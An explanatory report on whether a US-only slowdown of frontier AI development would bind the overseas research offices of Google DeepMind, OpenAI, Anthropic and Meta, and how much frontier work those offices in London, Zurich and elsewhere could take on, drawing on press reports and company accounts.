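# Overseas research offices of US AI labs: would a US-only slowdown bind them, and could frontier work move there?

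## What are these offices, and what would a US-only slowdown be?

An overseas research office is a site outside the United States where a US-controlled AI company does research, not only sales or support. The US companies that build the most capable AI models have such offices. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have research staff in London, Zurich, Paris, Tokyo and other cities. *UK seeks AI sovereignty while US tech companies expand in London* (Shehadi, 2026) reported in April that Anthropic would open London offices for 800 employees and that OpenAI would double its London staff of 200. Neither figure separates researchers from other staff. In the same month OpenAI shelved a plan to build a data centre in Britain, so its London staff was set to grow without a matching increase in computing capacity there.

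A US-only slowdown is any limit on frontier work that the US government, a US state or US companies adopt and other countries do not. Frontier work means the research and engineering that advances the most capable models. Suppose such a limit stopped a company from training its largest models in California next month. What its London staff could lawfully do the next day might differ from what they could do in practice. For example, British law might allow an engineer in London to start a large training run when she has no chips to run it on. She might also still have a working login to a data centre in Texas that she no longer has the right to use.

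### The stages of frontier work

The effect of a US-only slowdown depends largely on which part of the work it stops. Most of a company's research effort on a new model comes before the training run that produces it. Researchers train many much smaller models to learn which changes to the data, design or training method will improve a full-size model. They also use existing models to write synthetic data, which is text for other models to learn from, and train some models that the company never releases.

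All of this uses compute, meaning the specialised chips on which models train and run, and the data centres that house them. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final training runs of released models. It put the share spent on final runs at 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies. These are estimates of spending. Experiments probably make up a smaller share of the computation performed, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run.

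The large training run, or pretraining, is the stage in which a model works through an enormous dataset and acquires its basic abilities. It produces a set of weights, the numbers learned in training, and whoever holds them can run the model or train it further. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) described pretraining as the most expensive and time-consuming stage. This is consistent with the OpenAI estimate if pretraining is compared with any single experiment, since the experiments cost more only in total.

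Post-training starts from those weights and adds skills. Much of it is reinforcement learning, which scores the model's results and reinforces those that score well. Companies can improve a model at this stage without a bigger pretraining run. According to Epoch AI, the research institute that published Denain and Wu's estimates, OpenAI's GPT-5 used less compute in its final training than the earlier GPT-4.5, although GPT-5's total compute, including experiments, was probably higher. A rule based only on the size of the final run would have ranked GPT-5 below GPT-4.5.

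Staff and outside testers evaluate a model throughout development, checking what it can do and whether it stays within the limits its developer set. The company uses the results to decide whether to train the model further or release it.

Few of the people who do this work need to be near the chips. Technicians have to be in the data centre to install and repair hardware, but researchers and engineers send jobs to it over a network. This is as true in San Francisco as in London, because the companies mostly use other firms' machines. OpenAI owned no significant amount of AI compute in 2024 and rented what it used from cloud providers, according to Epoch AI. More recently, SpaceX has rented data-centre capacity to both Anthropic and Google, according to an Epoch AI survey of who uses AI chips. Staff can therefore start an experiment, a round of post-training or an evaluation from any office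 with a fast connection and the right permissions. In principle they can start a pretraining run the same way, though it ties up a very large cluster for weeks or months and needs a team on call to deal with faults.

The main constraint on overseas offices is permission to access the models, and it may be tightening. UA.News reported that Anthropic now trains its sensitive models on isolated computing clusters to make the weights harder to steal. This isolation need not exclude staff abroad, but a company that lets fewer people connect has to decide whether to keep access for its foreign offices. A London team without access to the newest weights could do little beyond small experiments.

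A slowdown that limited only large training runs would let much other research continue. By the 2024 estimate for OpenAI, as much as nine-tenths of research compute spending could fall outside the limit, minus whatever was spent on large models that were never released. When Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, for example, UA.News reported that the company continued its smaller-scale research, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected this to recover some of the lost time, but not nearly all of it. Under a similar pause, a London researcher who runs small experiments might notice little immediate change, but a London engineer who works on pretraining would have no run to work on unless the company found one elsewhere.

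### Branches and subsidiaries

What the company may do at its London office during a US-only slowdown depends partly on the office's legal form. A company can set up abroad as a branch or through a subsidiary. A branch is part of the company itself, so its staff work for the US corporation, which is directly responsible for what they do. A subsidiary is a separate company under the host country's law, and the parent owns its shares. It has its own directors, signs its own employment contracts and leases, and can sue and be sued in its own name.

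Courts treat the subsidiary and its parent as separate companies, but in practice they operate with little separation. As shareholder, the parent appoints the subsidiary's directors and can remove them. Daily instructions tend to come through research teams rather than the corporate hierarchy, so someone with a British employment contract may take direction from a manager in San Francisco.

The parent usually provides the money too. A research subsidiary has few customers of its own, and multinational groups commonly use a service contract under which the parent pays the subsidiary's costs plus a small margin. Under the same contract, the parent normally owns the results, so code written in London, and any weights trained with it, belong to the US company. Some groups instead keep valuable intellectual property in a foreign subsidiary for tax reasons.

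The parent company of the Anthropic group, for instance, is Anthropic, PBC, a Delaware corporation with its head office in San Francisco. Its shares are the ones offered to investors in Anthropic's *S-1*, the registration document for its stock-market listing in late 2026. An order to that corporation would automatically cover a London branch, because a branch is not a separate legal entity. It would cover a London subsidiary only if it extended to affiliates or required the parent to use its control to make the subsidiary comply. A subsidiary that continued anyway would then be defying its own shareholder while relying on that shareholder's money.

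### Task shift, staff transfer and company exit

A company that wanted to keep working could move the work abroad to one of three degrees. These differ greatly in speed and in how much of the company stays within reach of US law.

In a task shift, a company gives an existing overseas office work that people in the United States used to do. It reassigns projects and changes some access rights, but no staff move, and the chips also stay where they are if staff were already using them remotely. This could happen within days, but the office's size and skills limit what it can take on. A site that has only done evaluations can't take over a pretraining run simply because it is assigned one.

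A staff transfer moves employees from a US office to an overseas one. It gives the foreign office experience it lacks, but it requires visas and family decisions and causes months of delay. The parent company, its bank accounts and its model weights remain American.

A company exit moves the headquarters, ownership and assets out of US jurisdiction. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, argues that a full exit has to take the chips, employees, money and intellectual property, because the US government could still enforce restrictions on a company that rented its compute from US cloud providers. Redwood expected the government to block such a move, and expected a substantial backlash even if the company moved its staff and data centres out gradually.

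A task shift is by far the easiest of these to carry out, and a company could attempt one quickly and quietly. But it does the least to free the company from a US order, because the same US parent would still be paying the salaries and renting the chips.

### The forms a slowdown could take

The word slowdown covers delays, ceilings and temporary suspensions. It need not mean a halt, and some of the people now asking for one reject a halt outright: Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argued for a slower pace while calling a stop or a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". A US-only brake could come in any of these forms:

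- A company can pause its own work, as OpenAI did with frontier training in August 2026, according to Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*.
- Several companies can agree on a common limit, such as the capability ceiling that OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in November 2026, which Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) took care to distinguish from an actual agreement.
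- Congress can pass a law on developers, such as the Frontier Act, a bill that would let the government suspend the development of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, as reported in Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*.
- Congress can restrict large training runs or data centres on US soil, whoever owns them.
- The federal government can control the export of chips or models, a power that led Anthropic to suspend two of its models for several weeks in 2026, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.
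- A state can legislate for companies that do business there, as California has done, though CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that state measures so far centre on safety frameworks that developers must adopt and publish.

Whether a slowdown would bind the staff in London depends on its form. If a company pauses its own work, its managers can extend the pause to London by emailing the staff there. A pact among companies would work the same way if its wording covered their foreign offices.

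A law on developers applies to a company rather than a place. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, has argued for regulating business entities that pass a threshold, such as one for total annual spending on AI research or on compute. If the threshold counted worldwide spending, a company could not avoid it by spending through its London office.

A law that applied only to activity on US soil would have nearly the opposite effect. It would stop a run in a Texas data centre whether the person running it was in Palo Alto or London, but it would not cover a data centre in Norway. Export controls govern what crosses the border or reaches foreigners, so they could let the California office keep working while cutting the London office off from its own company's models. A state law that only requires companies to publish information slows them little. If California alone passed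 a law that did slow the work, a company would probably consider moving it to Nevada before Europe.

How much a company would want to get around a slowdown also depends on the form it takes. A company that paused because it doubts its own safeguards has little reason to move the same training run to another office, but one stopped by statute against its will has a strong reason to do so while its rivals are gaining on it.

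### Leakage

Leakage is the part of a restricted activity that moves out of the restricted area instead of ending. The term is common in climate policy, where a carbon price in one country can push steelmaking, and its emissions, into another. Economists express leakage as a rate. If a slowdown removes an amount *A* of frontier work in the United States and an amount *B* reappears abroad because of it, the rate is *B*/*A*. At a rate of zero, frontier work worldwide falls by as much as it does in the United States, and at a rate of one the worldwide total doesn't change.

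The rate depends on whether one counts staff hours or compute. A London office might take on a third of the paused staff hours but almost none of the paused compute, and the compute figure would matter more if the work was pretraining.

Most of the public argument about leakage concerns rivals. ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, objected to a US data-centre ban in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation* partly because developers could still build dangerous systems elsewhere. Lab heads have a similar worry. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that he would favour a pause if every company and country joined in, and both he and Amodei insisted that they could not slow down alone, as Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* reported. The employees who signed the July 2026 statement that Nolan covered likewise asked Washington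 to support an international effort. Few of the likely participants in a US-only slowdown have therefore asked for one, although the United States could adopt it without anyone else's consent.

Research findings would spread more easily within a company than to a rival. Denain and Wu pointed out that if most of the cost of a model lies in finding out what works, a follower who learns the answer can reproduce the result for a fraction of the price. Their evidence was inconclusive, since only one of the two Chinese followers clearly fitted the pattern. But a rival has to piece the answer together from publications, rumours and the behaviour of finished models, whereas a colleague in London may already have access to the experiment logs.

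If much of the work moved overseas this way, the slowdown would change where frontier work happens more than how fast it advances. Location determines which government can inspect the work and how well the company can guard the model's weights. According to the passage of Amodei's essay in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Anthropic delayed its pretraining mainly to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Had an overseas office started the same run in November on less secure machines, Anthropic would have kept its place in that race but made its weights easier to steal.

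## How much of Google's frontier work is done in London?

About a third of Google DeepMind's staff appear to work in Britain, but Google doesn't publish what share of its frontier work they do. Most of Google's frontier work goes into Gemini, its family of general-purpose AI models. Google's technical reports on Gemini credit it to one large team and don't give the authors' offices, so the evidence on the split comes from press reports and the annual accounts of DeepMind's British company. According to the press reports, the people in charge of Gemini are in California. According to the accounts, other companies owned by Alphabet, Google's parent, pay for the British company's research and employ the people who do it.

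### From London start-up to Google division

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014 for an estimated $650 million, according to IT Pro's *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis steps aside amid Google leadership shake-up*. Almost immediately, on 24 January 2014, all three founders resigned as directors of the British company, DeepMind Technologies Limited, according to its *Unaudited Abbreviated Accounts* (2014). Three new directors joined the same day, and one of them, Kenneth Yi, was still on the board when it approved the 2024 accounts. Hassabis continued to run the research as chief executive, but Google could now remove him.

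In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, the AI lab at its headquarters in Mountain View, California. The merged unit, Google DeepMind, kept its headquarters and chief executive in London, and researchers stayed on separate continents. People told Bloomberg that this complicated decisions and frustrated staff on both sides (*Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI*, published in The Straits Times).

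Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind in August 2026 and became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over daily operations and the development of Gemini, and he reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Hassabis, the best-known person at the London site, still works there on long-term strategy but no longer runs Google's frontier work.

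### Staff in London and at Google's other sites

Google DeepMind employed around 2,000 people in the UK in February 2026, according to City AM's *OpenAI backs London with hub expansion and new roles*. Wikipedia's article *Google DeepMind* put the whole unit at about 6,000 in 2025. These figures imply that about a third of its staff were in the UK, but both are rounded, are a year apart, and include operations staff as well as researchers. Google has also lost people since then.

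City AM reported that Google's UK arm as a whole had 7,029 employees in 2024, down from 7,422 a year earlier. Many of them sell advertising or build ordinary products, so the total is a poor guide to how much AI research Google does in London.

Google's other overseas sites do AI research on a smaller scale, or alongside a lot of unrelated work. Zurich is Google's largest engineering centre outside the United States, with several thousand staff, but many work on products such as Search, Maps and YouTube. Its AI researchers have produced important work, including much of the Vision Transformer, a widely used design for models that process images. Google opened an AI centre in Paris in February 2024 for about 300 researchers and engineers. Google DeepMind also has offices in Japan and India and has opened a research lab in Singapore, according to Banker.bg's *Google планира да удвои разходите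 си за технологии за изкуствен интелект* (2026), a Bulgarian summary of a Financial Times article. The press reports on who leads Gemini mention only Britain and California.

### Who runs Gemini, and from where

Kavukcuoglu had worked in London before moving to Mountain View. Bloomberg dated the move to 2026, while the Financial Times, as summarised in Insider.gr's *Google*, put it in 2025. Constantin (2026) wrote in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it* that oversight of Gemini moved with him. The August announcement mostly made an earlier change official. Albergotti (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* that Hassabis had been passing the daily management of Gemini to Kavukcuoglu for at least a year.

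Sebastian Borgeaud, who heads an important effort to improve Google's AI coding, also moved from Britain to California. Kavukcuoglu is the only Gemini co-lead still at Google, since the others have gone to rivals or start-ups. A Google employee told Bloomberg that Pichai and Google's co-founder Sergey Brin regularly visited the floor where the Gemini staff work, and that Hassabis was rarely there.

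Google says London remains an important hub, and its spending on property supports this. It has been moving teams into a new 11-storey building in King's Cross, according to The Next Web's *US AI giants are colonising London, and squeezing its startups*. *Google snaps up former UK HQ amid AI-driven spike in rents* (Shepherd, 2026) reports that Google also took over its former UK headquarters in November 2026, three months after the reshuffle. Google would be unlikely to do this if it planned to shrink its London staff, although the buildings also house people who don't work on Gemini.

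The reports of a move to California are about executives, and none describes a mass transfer of engineers. London researchers probably still do a substantial part of the work on Gemini, but their managers answer to Mountain View. London's share of the work may have grown. Fortune (2026) reported that Google had organised DeepMind more tightly around improving and selling Gemini, which some researchers thought was displacing the open-ended science that first attracted academics to the lab. If that applies to London, more of its staff now do frontier work than when Hassabis ran it, and they have less say over the direction of that work.

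Some employees also told Fortune (2026) that the reshuffle shifted power back to Mountain View and pulled DeepMind closer to the rest of Google. A former Google executive made a similar comment to the Guardian, according to InternetUA's *Деміс Гассабіс передає оперативне керівництво Google DeepMind* (2026). Google denied that Gemini's results had prompted the change and said that Hassabis had long been considering it. Kavukcuoglu now reports to Pichai, whether or not Hassabis chose the change.

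### How Google pays for the work

DeepMind Technologies Limited sells research to other Alphabet companies and has no other significant business. In DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024, the directors attribute its entire turnover of £1,325 million to research and development for the group. The equivalent accounts for DeepMind in 2021 and for DeepMind in 2017 show how the arrangement grew:

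| Year | Fees from other Alphabet companies | Administrative expenses |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | £40m | £164m |
| 2017 | £54m | £334m |
| 2020 | £826m | £780m |
| 2021 | £1,365m | £1,254m |
| 2023 | £1,527m | £1,391m |
| 2024 | £1,325m | £1,114m |

In 2017 the fees covered about a sixth of the expenses. By 2020 the fees exceeded the expenses, and they did so by about 10% in 2023 and 19% in 2024. The company has reported a profit in each of the last two years shown, but this doesn't mean that London could now support itself, because Alphabet companies are on both sides of the contract and agree the price, including a margin for DeepMind.

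Staff and related costs rose from £826 million in 2023 to £1,012 million in 2024, when they made up about nine-tenths of administrative expenses. Spread over 2,000 people, the 2024 total is roughly £500,000 each. The average is high but believable, because it includes more than salaries. The 2021 accounts mention pay in shares, and City AM cited pay data showing that senior AI engineers at Google in Britain can work towards packages well over £1 million.

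However, DeepMind Technologies Limited does not employ these people. Its directors state that other Alphabet companies employ the whole workforce and charge DeepMind for the cost, and Alphabet repeats this on its website in DeepMind's *Directors' Duties under section 172 of the Companies Act*. Neither statement names the employers, so another British subsidiary may employ some of the staff and a company elsewhere may employ the rest. An order addressed to DeepMind Technologies Limited alone would therefore apply to a company with no employees. The group could assign its researchers to other work without dismissing anyone.

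The company has almost no computing equipment either. Its information technology originally cost £709,000 and had a book value of zero by the end of 2023. The only physical assets with any remaining value were furniture and fittings worth £176,000. The company used 7.4 million kilowatt-hours of electricity and heating that year, an average of about 0.84 megawatts. That is enough for offices, but a cluster for training a frontier model can draw a hundred megawatts or more. London's researchers must be using machines that belong to other parts of Alphabet.

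The group may also have stopped charging London for much of this computing. Non-staff administrative expenses fell from about £564 million in 2023 to £102 million in 2024, and the directors attributed the overall fall in expenses to smaller charges from other group companies. They didn't say what those charges had been for, but in 2021 they had named technical infrastructure as one of the main reasons costs were rising, so computing is a likely candidate.

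The accounts don't state who owns the results, but DeepMind describes its business as contract research. The client usually owns the results of such work, so Alphabet probably owns DeepMind's. DeepMind's books list no intangible assets except £1.2 million of goodwill, but this is only weak evidence that Alphabet owns the research, because accounting rules usually require companies to treat research as an expense even when they own a valuable result.

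If Google stopped paying its fees to DeepMind, DeepMind would find it hard to use its savings without Google's cooperation. At the end of 2024 it had net assets of £556 million, enough in principle for about six months of staff costs. But its largest asset was £459 million owed by other Alphabet companies, part of which was cash DeepMind had placed in a shared group account. Google LLC, the main US operating company, had also promised to support DeepMind financially for at least a year so that it could pay its debts.

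Alphabet also controls the board. Companies House's *Company Overview for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED (07386350)* lists one controlling shareholder, DeepMind Holdings Limited, which can appoint and remove the directors. DeepMind Holdings is a British company owned by Alphabet. The two directors who approved the 2024 accounts were Yi and Valentine Bohan, and neither Hassabis nor Kavukcuoglu was on the board. One director lives in the United States and the other in Ireland, according to CorpSignals' *Deepmind Technologies Limited*, an unofficial copy of the register.

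### The attempt to become independent

DeepMind's founders tried to loosen this control by negotiating with Google for years over a separate legal structure, Parmy Olson reported in the Wall Street Journal in May 2021. One idea was a legal structure designed for non-profits, because the founders thought no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Google ended the talks, and DeepMind's managers told their staff that spring. Sebastian Mallaby, who has written a book about Hassabis, said Hassabis was not always attached to the Google deal, according to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026).

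The founders had little legal power in these talks because they had left the board in 2014, and Google owned and funded the company. But they could leave and perhaps take colleagues with them, a serious threat in a field with few experienced researchers. Hassabis may have benefited from this leverage again in 2024. In one of the two competing accounts of his departure that Constantin described, he demanded and got more control after an embarrassing failure of Google's image generator. But this was authority within Google's management, and by 2026 Google had moved it to California.

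If the earlier talks had given DeepMind an independent board and ownership of its models, an order to Google under a US-only slowdown would not automatically have stopped DeepMind's work, and the board could have looked for funding and computers elsewhere. As things stand, Google's managers can stop research in London, without the consent of anyone who works there, by reassigning staff or closing their accounts on Google's computers.

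### What London could do alone

London is a strong candidate to take over work from Google's US offices if Google wants this and the law allows it. Its staff already work on Gemini and know the methods, so Google would not have to build a new team first. Experiments and post-training would be the easiest work to hand over. A large pretraining run would be harder, because several of the people who might lead it have moved to Mountain View or left the company. Kavukcuoglu and Borgeaud worked in Britain until recently and could perhaps return, but moving staff would take longer than reassigning work.

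Even then, London would depend on the rest of Google for computing power. Google uses its own chips for Gemini, and Alphabet decides how many to build and where to put them. Alphabet planned up to $205 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to Bloomberg, more than a hundred times what DeepMind's British company received in fees in 2024. Banker.bg reported that Pichai said early in the year that this spending would go mainly to Google DeepMind and cloud computing. Google DeepMind as a whole therefore has a very strong claim on Alphabet's computers, but the unit is now run from California.

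The London office would be in a much worse position if Google itself had to stop. London's managers could not keep using Google's money, code and weights against Google's instructions. They would have to rent other machines, rebuild much of the software that Google has developed for its own chips, and work without Gemini's weights unless Google agreed to license them. The only important resource the staff could take with them would be their extensive knowledge of how to train a frontier model.

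Non-compete agreements could delay London staff who wanted to leave Google during a slowdown and continue their work elsewhere, though they wouldn't restrict work at Google itself. Business Insider reported in April 2025, citing former employees, that Google DeepMind had put some UK staff under these agreements, which stop people from joining a rival for a set period after they leave. Six months was common for researchers working on Gemini, and some senior staff faced a year. Google kept paying them during that period and said it used the agreements selectively. California law generally makes non-competes void, so an engineer in Mountain View could move to a competitor much sooner than a colleague doing the same job in London. A British court would enforce one only if it went no further than was reasonable to protect the employer's business.

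David Silver, a distinguished researcher in DeepMind's London office, left in 2026 to found Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round, according to Bloomberg. DeepMind's British company spent more than that on staff in 2024, not counting compute. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left with three colleagues to start Discovery Loop in August 2026. Alphabet became a founding investor and will supply the new company's cloud computing.

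## What do OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta do in London, Zurich, Paris and Tokyo?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta do some frontier work outside the United States, but with far fewer people than Google. OpenAI and Anthropic each had about 200 staff in London in the spring of 2026, roughly a tenth of Google DeepMind's workforce in Britain, and many of them sell products or support customers. Anthropic also has a team of about 20 in Zurich that helps to train Claude, its family of models. Meta's Paris laboratory built the company's first Llama model in 2023, but most of the people who built it have left. The offices in Tokyo and most other cities mainly handle sales.

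The companies rarely publish staff numbers by city, so the table has gaps. For Meta, the second column gives the year research began in that city.

| Office | Opened | Staff | Researchers | Main work | Date of figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, London | 2023 | about 200; room for 544 from 2027 | about 30 | Research (data, evaluation, alignment, reliability) and sales | April 2026; researchers, February 2026 |
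| OpenAI, Zurich | 2024 | unknown | unknown; all three founders left in 2025 | Research when it opened | mid-2025 |
| OpenAI, Dublin | 2023 | unknown; 450 hires planned | unknown | European headquarters; applied AI lab planned | October 2026 |
| OpenAI, Paris | 2024 | unknown | unknown | Mainly sales | none |
| OpenAI, Tokyo | 2024 | unknown | unknown | Mainly sales | none |
| Anthropic, London | 2023 | over 200; space leased for 800 | unknown | Research and sales | April 2026 |
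| Anthropic, Zurich | 2025 | about 20; room for 150 | unknown | Research (multimodal training, post-training); some sales | November 2026 |
| Anthropic, Paris and Munich | announced 2025 | unknown | unknown | Mainly sales, with policy | none |
| Anthropic, Tokyo | 2025 | unknown | unknown | Mainly sales | none |
| Anthropic, Milan | 2026 | unknown | unknown | Mainly sales, with policy | none |
| Meta, Paris | 2015 | unknown | unknown | Research | none |
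| Meta, London | about 2018 | unknown | unknown | Research and products | none |
| Meta, Zurich | 2016 | unknown | unknown | Virtual reality; large models since 2025 | none |

### OpenAI in London

OpenAI opened its first office outside the United States in London in mid-2023, according to ITPro's *‘A huge vote of confidence’*. In February 2026 the company said it would make London its largest research hub outside San Francisco. It promised that its researchers there, then about 30 people, would "own key components of OpenAI's frontier model development", according to Tech.eu's *OpenAI to establish London as biggest research hub outside the US*. This means they would be responsible for those components rather than help a team elsewhere. OpenAI named four areas: data, evaluation, alignment and reliability.

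Data research is the closest of these to core training. It covers what a model learns from, including how to filter existing text and generate more, and both pretraining and post-training depend on it. OpenAI manages at least part of this work from Britain. Phoebe Thacker leads the London site and is also the company's global head of data research programmes, according to ITPro's *OpenAI announces first permanent London office in UK expansion push*. Evaluation and alignment are also part of frontier work, and developers do much of their alignment work during post-training. Reliability probably means making models fail less often on long or difficult tasks.

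The list leaves out the large training run, the design of new models and the software that keeps thousands of chips working together. OpenAI was trying to attract recruits, so it would probably have mentioned pretraining if London had led any of it. However, a press announcement is a poor guide to who does what, and some London staff may well work on the omitted areas.

OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that researchers in London were already contributing to GPT-5.2 and to Codex, the company's coding tool, City AM reported. They therefore had access to current models and worked on them, but it is unclear how central they were, since a contribution can be anything from testing a model to designing its training.

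By April 2026 OpenAI had about 200 people in London, in research, engineering, customer support, marketing and sales. Researchers made up about 15% of them, assuming the number of researchers had not changed since February. That share probably understates the research effort, because engineers who build training software may not count as researchers.

OpenAI's UK subsidiary employed an average of 110 people in 2025 and spent £117.8 million on research and development, up from £48.2 million in 2024, according to its accounts (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*). At an average cost of £2.3 million per employee, the 2025 research and development spending would pay for about 50 people.

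Research spending at OpenAI's UK subsidiary grew more slowly than its other spending. Research and development costs were about three-quarters of its £64.6 million in administrative expenses in 2024, and about 45% of £264.1 million in 2025. If all the research costs fall within those expenses, research spending rose by a factor of about 2.4, while spending on everything else rose about ninefold. Share awards inflate both figures. They made up £168 million of the subsidiary's £258 million in staff costs in 2025, and their accounting cost can rise with the value of OpenAI's shares even if the subsidiary hires nobody.

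OpenAI's subsidiary charges its US parent for research, as DeepMind's British company does. The OpenAI subsidiary's turnover of £293 million exceeded its administrative expenses by about 11%. It has its own employees, unlike DeepMind Technologies Limited.

In April 2026 OpenAI leased 88,500 square feet in King's Cross, with space for 544 people, according to Ingham. It expects to open the office, its first permanent site in London, in 2027. OpenAI declined to say how many research jobs it will add, so the lease shows only that it intends to grow. Google DeepMind is the obvious place to recruit. Chen said that OpenAI had hired from it before and would offer "very competitive" pay. Google DeepMind's non-compete agreements could delay some of these moves.

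OpenAI is hiring almost as many people in Dublin, the site of its European headquarters. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI adds 200 Dublin jobs and builds its second applied AI lab*, put planned Irish hiring at 450. An applied lab normally finds uses for existing models and adapts them to customers' needs, so the new lab's name doesn't suggest that it will train OpenAI's next frontier model.

### The Zurich team that changed employers

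Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai, who had worked together at Google DeepMind, set up OpenAI's Zurich office in late 2024. Meta hired all three in mid-2025 for its new superintelligence effort, and OpenAI confirmed that they had left, according to OODA Loop's *Meta Poaches Three OpenAI Researchers*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Meta became Beyer's third US employer in Zurich within a year. He denied receiving a $100 million signing bonus and said he would stay in the city, The Decoder reported.

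It is unclear whether OpenAI has rebuilt the office since then, though it may have hired other researchers there before or after the founders left. But an office that loses all its founders within months of opening can't be relied on for a large project. The following February, OpenAI chose London for its main overseas hub.

Neil Houlsby, the head of Anthropic's Zurich office, is another former colleague from the same group. He, Beyer, Kolesnikov and Zhai were among the twelve people who wrote the 2020 paper on the Vision Transformer, Google's image-processing design. All four left Google for rivals that wanted to do research in Zurich.

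This makes a small overseas office easy to create but also easy to lose. A US company that wanted people in Zurich with experience training models could hire a team that already lived there, without arranging visas. But during a US-only slowdown, that team would have little reason to stay if a competitor offered it work that was still allowed.

### Anthropic in Zurich and London

Houlsby joined Anthropic in February 2025 after ten years at Google DeepMind. Euronews (2025) described Zurich as Anthropic's third European office, after London in 2023 and Dublin in 2024. According to Swiss IT Magazine's *Anthropic startet in Zürich, Neil Houlsby leitet Niederlassung*, he planned to work there on the development and infrastructure of large language models, with a focus on multimodal abilities, such as handling images as well as text. In a statement published by Greater Zurich Area, which promotes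 the region to foreign companies, Houlsby tied this work directly to Claude's training. Models usually learn to interpret images partly during pretraining, so his team may well contribute to that stage.

Recent job advertisements are consistent with the Zurich office having a role in core training. HeadTopics' *Anthropic expandiert in der Schweiz* listed openings there for research engineers in "Production Model Post-Training" and "Cybersecurity RL". The first job would involve post-training the models that Anthropic releases. The second probably involves using reinforcement learning (RL) to improve or control a model's hacking skills. The article is garbled in places (it gives a salary as 22 weeks of parental leave), so it is weak evidence for anything except the job titles, which are specific and fit what Houlsby has described.

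Anthropic's Zurich office is still small, with 20 employees in November 2026, according to Blick's *Mit diesen Megalöhnen lockt KI-Riese Anthropic in Zürich*. The company has reportedly leased 2,500 square metres in a former post office. The space would hold about 150 workplaces, and Anthropic declined to comment on it, according to finanzen.ch's *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026). Both articles took the lease details from the Tages-Anzeiger, a Zurich newspaper.

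Some of those desks will go to sales staff. HeadTopics reported that Anthropic is building a Zurich sales team for Swiss banks and drug companies, which it had served mainly from Munich. Anthropic advertised salaries of 280,000 to 680,000 francs for engineers and researchers in the spring, so it seems willing to pay for experienced people. They have to be in the office only a quarter of the time, which suits work run on remote computers.

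London is about ten times larger, but what its researchers do is harder to establish. City AM's *UK chief executives scramble as Anthropic expands London AI hub* put Anthropic's staff there at more than 200 in April 2026 and reported that its new office would have room for 800. British officials were courting the company at the time. Anthropic still had about 200 people in London in late May, according to CNA's *Anthropic to boost hiring in Europe after opening Milan office*.

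Pip White, who heads Anthropic's business in northern Europe, called London one of the company's most important research and commercial hubs outside the United States, Eastern Eye reported. White runs sales across Britain, Ireland, the Nordic countries and several other markets from London, so the commercial part of the office must be substantial. The research part probably is too, but her statement doesn't give their relative size. The 800 planned desks are not a count of researchers, and they may not all be filled soon.

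For comparison, Anthropic had fewer than 500 employees in New York at the start of 2026 and expected more than 1,000 by the end of the year, according to Fortune (2026). Its New York building has space for 1,700 desks, more than twice as many as the London office. Even with both of its new European offices full, Anthropic would still have more room in New York, which isn't its headquarters.

Staff numbers may become a less useful measure of what an office can do. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to the company's stock-market filing, as reported by Rai in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. The average volume of code per engineer in the preceding three months was more than 45 times the 2024 average. Volume is a poor measure of useful work, since a model can write long programs that achieve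 little, and the company had an interest in impressing investors. But Anthropic also uses Claude to run experiments, generate training data and automate evaluations. With unlimited access to Claude, 20 people in Zurich could do work that would have needed a much bigger team two years ago. If a US-only slowdown cut off that access, Zurich would lose both this help and the model it was trying to improve.

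### Offices that mainly sell

Anthropic puts its other offices where its customers are. In November 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced offices in Paris and Munich as regional hubs for "commercial growth, policy collaboration, and partnership development". It also promised that its European staff would cover everything from research to operations, but this referred to Europe as a whole. Thomas Remy, who was put in charge of southern Europe and works in Paris, had built a sales team for data and AI at Google's cloud business. The Milan office opened in May 2026 with sales, marketing and technical support, and the company planned to add policy staff.

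When Anthropic opened its Milan office, its head of international business told Reuters that the Paris and Munich offices would get "a lot bigger" to meet demand for Claude abroad. Anthropic had planned since 2025 to triple its staff outside the United States, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to triple international headcount, add offices following latest funding round* (2025) described Zurich as the European office reportedly focused on research. Anthropic's total staff grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, so the share working abroad may not have grown.

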